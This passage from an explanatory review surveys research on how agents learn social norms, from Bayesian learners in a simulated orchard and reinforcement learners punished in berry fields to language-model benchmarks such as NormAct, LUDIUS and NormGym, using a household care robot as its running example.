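A community keeps its norms only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members are gone. To test this, Oldenburg and Tan put six agents in the orchard, two in each role, with limited lifespans and staggered ages. Three of the six were experienced. When an agent died, a novice took over its role, starting with a 5% belief in every norm. Every 10 steps, each agent randomly drew which norms to obey.

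The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applies to everyone, so a novice could learn it from five others at once. But the agents could not reliably pass on the obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice the time the learner had in the main test, and they eventually collectively forgot them.

Oldenburg and Tan had not expected this. They point out that only agents in a role can demonstrate its duties, so a novice cleaner has just one other cleaner to watch. They also suspect that the random drawing contributes, because fulfilling an obligation takes many steps and an agent gives up partway if its next draw leaves the obligation out.

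A rough calculation shows how this could make compliance fall from one agent to the next. Suppose a duty takes 30 steps to fulfil, so an agent has to draw it three times in a row. An agent that is 90% sure of the duty will fulfil it 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. That is below the 78% needed to convince an observer, so the next agent will be less sure of the duty and fulfil it less often. A prohibition avoids this problem because an agent can obey it in a single step.

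Norms can also arise in this world without anyone to teach them. When three novices started with no norms, each one's random trials gave the others something to observe, and over 300 steps they converged on shared beliefs. Many of the resulting rules served no purpose. For example, a ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6 of the 13 runs (the paper prints this as 0.46%, but 6/13 is about 46%). These rules do not meet Malle and colleagues' definition of norms, because no agent demands that another follow them.

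### Learning from punishment

The orchard agents never objected to one another's actions. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out because designers can often build in the motivation to comply, so a machine needs to learn only what the norms are. They note that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. The evidence can be strong. In the earlier example of a rebuke in the study, one rebuke multiplied the odds by 50, about as much as six passed-up apples would.

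Other researchers have built agents that start with no idea of a norm and learn by trial and error from rewards and punishments. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes groups of eight agents that look for berries and see only the pixels around them. Pink berries are poisonous and reduce the value of every further berry from 4 points to 1. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, so an agent can hardly work out from experience which berry poisoned it.

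Agents learn to avoid a poisonous berry much more easily when eating it is taboo. The others see an agent change colour when it eats the forbidden berry, and any of them can punish it with a beam that takes away 35 points. This helps agents learn because the penalty comes soon after the mistake. The group did better still when the researchers added a second taboo on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues suggest that this pointless rule gives agents more practice at punishing. Unlike learning to avoid a particular berry, skill at spotting and punishing offenders carries over from one taboo to another.

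The agents didn't have to discover the norms, though. The researchers had decided which berries were taboo, and the simulation marked offenders automatically. It also gave an agent 15 points for punishing a marked offender and deducted 20 for punishing anyone else.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed taboos. Sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, which grow best when one colour dominates. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. They can replant berries in any colour and zap one another. Only the group's pattern of zapping makes an act right or wrong.

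Each agent has a *classifier*, a neural network that takes a single image and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. The classifier trains on every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, including those its own agent didn't see. An agent receives a small bonus for zapping someone its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses twice that amount for zapping anyone else.

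This amplified whatever punishment habits happened to appear early. The agents coordinated better on one colour than agents without the classifier, and earned more even after subtracting the penalties they received. But some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred, because by chance they had started punishing agents for choosing other colours.

In a related game about cleaning up pollution, agents whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got rapidly worse. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish why. One possibility they suggest is that once punishment has suppressed an act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden. They solved the problem by freezing the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps.

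These agents had no list of candidate rules, but their colours helped them. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and one that has been eating without planting tends to turn grey, so a single image is enough to show what an agent has been doing. In the care robot's house, a person who has just played the radio in the study looks the same as one who hasn't. Vinitsky and his co-authors acknowledge that their classifier can learn only norms that come with a visible cue, and suggest using short video clips instead of single images.

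### Is it really orders of magnitude less experience?

Oldenburg and Tan report that their learner needs "orders of magnitude" less experience than trial-and-error methods, and the raw step counts support this. Their learner found most of the norms within 300 steps, while the agents in the berry field did most of their learning over the first 100 million steps, about 330,000 times as many.

| | Oldenburg and Tan | Vinitsky and colleagues |
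|---|---|---|
| One example | One action by another agent | One chance to punish, and whether the agent took it |
| Amount of experience | 900 actions (three agents for 300 steps) | Up to 100 million steps |
| Who supplied the candidate rules | The researchers, who listed 68 | Nobody |
| How it identified the context | It could see the full state of the world | From one image |
| What carried over | Any place or agent that fits the rule, in the same world | Similar-looking scenes in the same world |

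But the two kinds of agent had different things to learn. Those in the berry field had to learn from raw pixels how to move, eat, plant and zap, and how much reward each brought. The orchard learner started with a working model of its world, knowledge of the other agents' goals, and a vocabulary that could express all five norms briefly. All five were also guaranteed to be among the norms it considered. As with the thirty questions about the house, the learner needed less data mostly because of what it had before it saw anything.

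The orchard learner also had norms to copy, while the berry planters had to create theirs together, which is harder. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), 24 agents likewise had to settle on one of five berry colours with nobody to learn from. Oldenburg and Tan cite this paper for the claim that trial and error takes millions of steps.

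The step count also leaves out the learner's imagined experience. On every second step, the learner looks up to 20 steps ahead. If it did this separately for each of the other three agents under each of the 68 candidate norms, it would imagine 3 × 68 × 150 × 20, or about 600,000, steps in one episode. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that their method takes more computation. This is usually a good trade for a care robot, because computing is cheap and mistakes in front of the family are serious.

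A fairer comparison would put both learners in the same orchard with the same experienced agents, and give the trial-and-error learner a map and the ability to collect apples beforehand. Oldenburg and Tan did not run this comparison. Their learner would probably still win, because trial and error generally needs many repetitions even in a familiar world, but there is no good evidence that it would win by a factor of 330,000. A smaller and more useful claim is that a robot that can already plan, recognise what people want and express the right rules can pick up a new norm from a few dozen observations, without anyone teaching it.

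Unlearning the norm may be harder. A frozen classifier can't learn that the group's norm has changed. The Bayesian learner can, but it never discounts old evidence. With the percentages used above, a robot that had seen people comply 100 times would need to see 27 violations before its estimated probability of the norm fell below 50%. If the grandson finishes school in June and the family starts using the study as a television room, the robot could keep moving quietly past the door for weeks.

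## Tests of language-model agents in communities with unknown rules

The orchard learner could consider only the 68 norms on its list. A language model doesn't need a list, because it can put almost any rule into words. It has also learned a great deal from text and images about how people behave. If it could use this knowledge to pick up local norms, it might learn them from as few examples as a child does.

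It would have to do this by *in-context learning*, in which a pretrained model adapts to examples in its input without retraining. Suppose a language model controls the care robot, and on Tuesday its input includes a log of Monday's events. At nine the daughter objected when the robot approached the bathroom, but at ten nobody objected when it approached again, with the bathroom empty. A model that learns in context will have the robot check whether anyone is inside before entering. The model has not changed, so if somebody deletes the log, the robot will lose what it learned from it.

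Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of the field, contrast this with fine-tuning, which stores new evidence by changing the model's parameters. They also point out that evidence in the input may teach a robot an unfamiliar rule or only help it identify a routine it already knows.

A robot that waits outside an occupied bathroom may have learned to do so from the daughter, or from thousands of texts before it was switched on. Its behavior can look the same in either case. To tell recall from learning, researchers have to use norms that the model could not have known in advance.

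### Familiar manners

Models often fail to act even on norms they know. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models 550 simulated scenes, each with an image, an everyday goal and a list of possible actions. The model could reach each goal by either following a norm or breaking it, for example by using the crosswalk or walking across the road elsewhere, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers named a general topic, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the rule.

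The models can surely explain what a crosswalk is for, so the main problem seems to be failing to detect when a norm applies. In a further test with Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao and colleagues described the relevant objects and their positions without mentioning any rule. Compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% reached when they stated the rule. Giving the model five general norms from a collection of 150,000 entries raised compliance only to 24.5%. The descriptions were a strong hint, though, because people had chosen which objects to describe.

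A care robot that walks in on the grandmother without knocking may therefore have already learned that people knock. Whether a robot knocks is no evidence of whether it can learn a new norm.

### When a household reverses a custom

*LUDIUS* tests whether a model follows local rules or custom by using rules that reverse the custom. The 11 scenes in its reversal test come from a simulated family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The original household rules, which are given in writing, require the robot to serve elders before children, as is customary, while the reversed rules require it to serve the children first. The researchers counted only scenes in which a model had succeeded under the original rule, so a failure after the reversal was less likely to mean that the scene was too hard.

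| Model | Scenes passed under the original rule | Of these, also passed when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

None of these models clearly reverted to the usual custom, since Gemini's one failure came from searching its memory until it ran out of permitted calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used both hands to give an elder an object when the rules called for it, and one hand when the rules were reversed. GPT-4o's perfect score comes from a single scene. Even the best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, make mistakes with written rules, and succeeded in only 87% of all 100 scenes with this family.

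Huang and colleagues recommend a similar first test for any robot that learns in context, in which researchers change the evidence that defines the task, keep everything else the same and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. Most of these models pass when the evidence is a written rule, but in the care robot's house the evidence is mostly what people do and what they object to.

### A café with an arbitrary rule

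In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that AI systems need *normative competence*, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust their actions accordingly. People keep changing their norms through everyday interaction, so a system that relies only on values fixed during training can't keep up.

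The essay also explains how a newcomer can learn a community's unwritten rules. The community permits a behavior if people reliably do it without punishment, and forbids it if people avoid it even though it would benefit them, or if others punish it.

*NormGym*, which Hadfield co-wrote, tests whether an agent can learn norms from such evidence. Its 50 norms are deliberately pointless, like the taboo on harmless berries in the simulations by Köster and colleagues, so that a model can't succeed by recalling good manners. The norms fall into four families.

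| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Customers in orange, green and blue shirts must each sit in a different area |

The model plays a newcomer in a café drawn on a grid, with five to nine scripted customers. At each step, it can move one cell in any of four directions or wait. It has two goals to complete in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. Each time it breaks the norm, it loses 20 points and is marked with a red cross for one step. Other offenders get the same mark. One scripted customer always ignores the norm, which gives the newcomer a chance to see someone else punished.

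The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each one, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. The researchers freeze the final guess and run six tests, three in the same café with new starting positions and three in a different layout, such as a pharmacy or a library. They arrange each test so the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, which makes it hard to comply by luck. A newcomer could still avoid breaking the norm by standing still, so the main score, *joint success*, counts only tests in which it reaches both goals without a violation.

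| Who played the newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, simpler network | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learner, network for spatial patterns | 12.7% | 2.0% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. All three leading models scored at most a few points lower in a new layout. A guess phrased as "leave by the left door" applies in a pharmacy as well as in a café.

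The reinforcement learners started from scratch and had a million steps of practice with each norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models. They mostly learned to avoid punishment by doing nothing. In the café tests, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they never tried to move. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler network reached every goal but scored only 6.7% on joint success.

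Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes entirely from the queueing norms, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%. On the other 34 norms, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, at 55% to 50%. Each model had only one learning session per norm, so its three café tests on that norm all depend on the same final guess. The ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

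These scores were also out of date by the time they appeared, because newer models were already available, including several of those in the table of reversed customs. Nobody has reported how the newer models perform in the café.

### Were the models only copying?

A newcomer could copy the other customers and succeed without understanding the norm. To check this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the scripted customers an extra habit. In some cases they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. Nobody punished anyone for not sharing the habit.

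GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms, which is decent evidence that it was not simply copying. It did worse on the two norms that forbid leaving by a particular door. In one of them, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the customers' pauses and missed the rule about the door. Confusing habits with norms in this way can also lead the care robot to over-learn.

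Over-learning lowers joint success only when a false rule stops the newcomer from reaching a goal. This helps explain how Claude Opus 5 could score best despite the many false rules in its final guesses. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such rules may add only a few extra steps in the café, but a care robot that avoided half the house for no reason would not be very useful.

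### The 173 ignored moves

To see what the models learned from, the researchers compared their guesses with the true norm after every step. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after other customers' violations and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. The stronger models did most of their learning in the first 50 steps, and their guesses hardly improved after that, although they kept breaking the norm and getting punished. GPT-5.6 Sol scored all the guesses, including its own. Thirty people checked a sample of its scores and agreed with about 70% of them.

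In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six cells of a customer from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it had the chance to see other customers make 173 such moves without punishment. It kept the belief until step 96, when it received a penalty for a move of its own.

The instructions explained that a red cross marks a violation but not that every violation gets one, so the lack of crosses could have meant that the community rarely punished violations. But even if people punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 violations in a row going unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million. By contrast, three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single observed act, and the orchard learner reached high confidence in one after about ten apples had been passed up.

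The averages are weaker evidence than this case. An ideal learner would also update its beliefs less after a typical compliant move than after a violation, because most compliant moves would look the same with or without the norm. For example, someone walking to the counter reveals nothing about which door is forbidden. The difference between how much the model updates after its own violations and after other people's is stronger evidence, because a punishment is evidence of the norm whoever receives it.

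However, the design of the test contributes to that gap. The main text describes a lasting record of "observed violations", but the appendix shows that this record holds only the newcomer's own violations. The next table shows what the model's input contains after each kind of event.

| Event | At the time | During the next ten steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer breaks the norm | A red cross and a written note | A written record of the violation | A written record of up to five such steps |
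| Another customer breaks the norm | A red cross in the image | That customer's positions, without the cross | Nothing |
| Another customer complies | No red cross in the image | That customer's positions | Nothing |

Once the image changes, the record no longer shows whether a customer complied or was punished by the community. The model can keep this information only by mentioning it in its reasoning, which stays in the input for ten steps, or in its current guess. The system records the model's own violations automatically, but the model has to notice other people's violations in the image and write them down. People used the same interface, but they could also remember what they had seen.

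This can't be the whole explanation for the 173 moves. They averaged about three per step, so the latest images kept providing evidence against the belief. A model could have rejected the belief without long-term memory by checking it against what had just happened. Researchers could measure how much the record matters by repeating the test with a log of everyone's moves and punishments, but *NormGym* doesn't report such a test.

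### Can training help?

The researchers also tried to make a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, better at learning norms. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise.

| Exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another customer's move breaks the norm | 0% |
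| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

There were three café tests for each of 17 norms, so 13.7% is 7 successes out of 51, and 3.9% is 2. The mixture of exercises may be better, but the difference is only five tests. The model that practised only judging did not get the preliminary training in how to act that the others received, so its score of zero is not a fair measure of that exercise.

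The model improved at the exercises. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 80% at judging other customers' moves and from 17% to 47% at picking the norm from a list. But when it played the newcomer, it still hardly changed its guesses after seeing what happened to others.

One possible reason is that the model had practised interpreting evidence that it no longer received in the café. Each exercise came with a history of every customer's positions and punishments, but the café presumably provided only the usual short record. In any case, the experiment can't show whether training would help the leading models, because it used a far smaller one.

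### Did people do better?

The paper's human score of 88% on joint success is based on the best performance anyone achieved on each norm, rather than on average performance. Fifty adults each tried two norms, covering 25 norms in total. The researchers wanted only to confirm that people can solve the tasks.

The best of several attempts can be much better than a typical one. A hundred attempts at 25 norms average four per norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88), and the average person would do worse than Claude Opus 5. But if some norms were easy for everyone and others were too hard for everyone, the average could be close to 88%. The published 88% fits both possibilities, so it doesn't show that people are better than the best model.

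People may still learn differently. Most participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. These are self-reports, and nobody tested them by, for example, hiding the other customers' punishments.

### From the grid to the house

A physical robot needs both evidence about what to do and the skill to do it, and in-context learning supplies only the evidence. Huang and colleagues describe a packing robot that can grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order in which to pack them. Similarly, the care robot can already carry towels but has to learn when to bring them into the bathroom.

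The two main tests therefore have some bearing on real robots, but they simplify different parts of the problem.

| | Café on a grid | Reversed customs |
|---|---|---|
| One example | One move, with or without a punishment | A written household rule |
| Number used | 200 moves of its own and up to 1,800 by others | One statement of the rule |
| Who supplied the candidate rules | Nobody; the model wrote its own | The researchers, who stated the rule |
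| How it identified the context | It had to work out which features mattered | The rule named the context, and the model recognised it from images and speech |
| What carried over | New starting positions and layouts | Not tested beyond the scene |

The newcomer in the café knows everybody's exact position and sees a red cross as soon as someone breaks the norm. A robot in a house might hear the daughter sigh ten minutes later and have to work out whether she was sighing about the towels or something at work. The scripted customers never change the norm, and they all agree on it except the one who ignores it.

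A robot also has to follow the norms it has learned when it physically carries out a task. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can put an object in the right place and still break a rule about holding it by the handle. On the grid, knowing that it must leave by the left door is nearly enough for the newcomer to do so, because each move takes it exactly one cell.

A robot also keeps what it learns in context only as long as it has the record. This is a weakness if the robot forgets Monday's rebuke by Friday, but it can be an advantage when norms change. If the family turns the study into a television room, somebody can delete the note about keeping quiet there and the robot will change its behaviour at once, whereas the Bayesian learner would need to see dozens of violations. But the robot or someone else has to notice that the note is out of date, and the models in the café were slow to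 reconsider their own guesses.

### A task for children and models

No study seems to have given young children and language models the same norm-learning task. The participants in the café were 18 to 50 years old. The puppet experiments also relied on children's objections, which the café task doesn't allow because the newcomer can only move or wait.

The exercise in which the small model judged another customer's move is the most similar to the children's task. Researchers could use it to compare the leading models directly with children, but they would have to give those models the same exercise, let children watch the same café, and count objections to harmless moves.

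Researchers could instead show models videos of the puppet games. To match the three-year-olds, a model would have to object to the puppet about twice as often after a confident performance as after an improvised one. They would have to invent new games, though, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of daxing.
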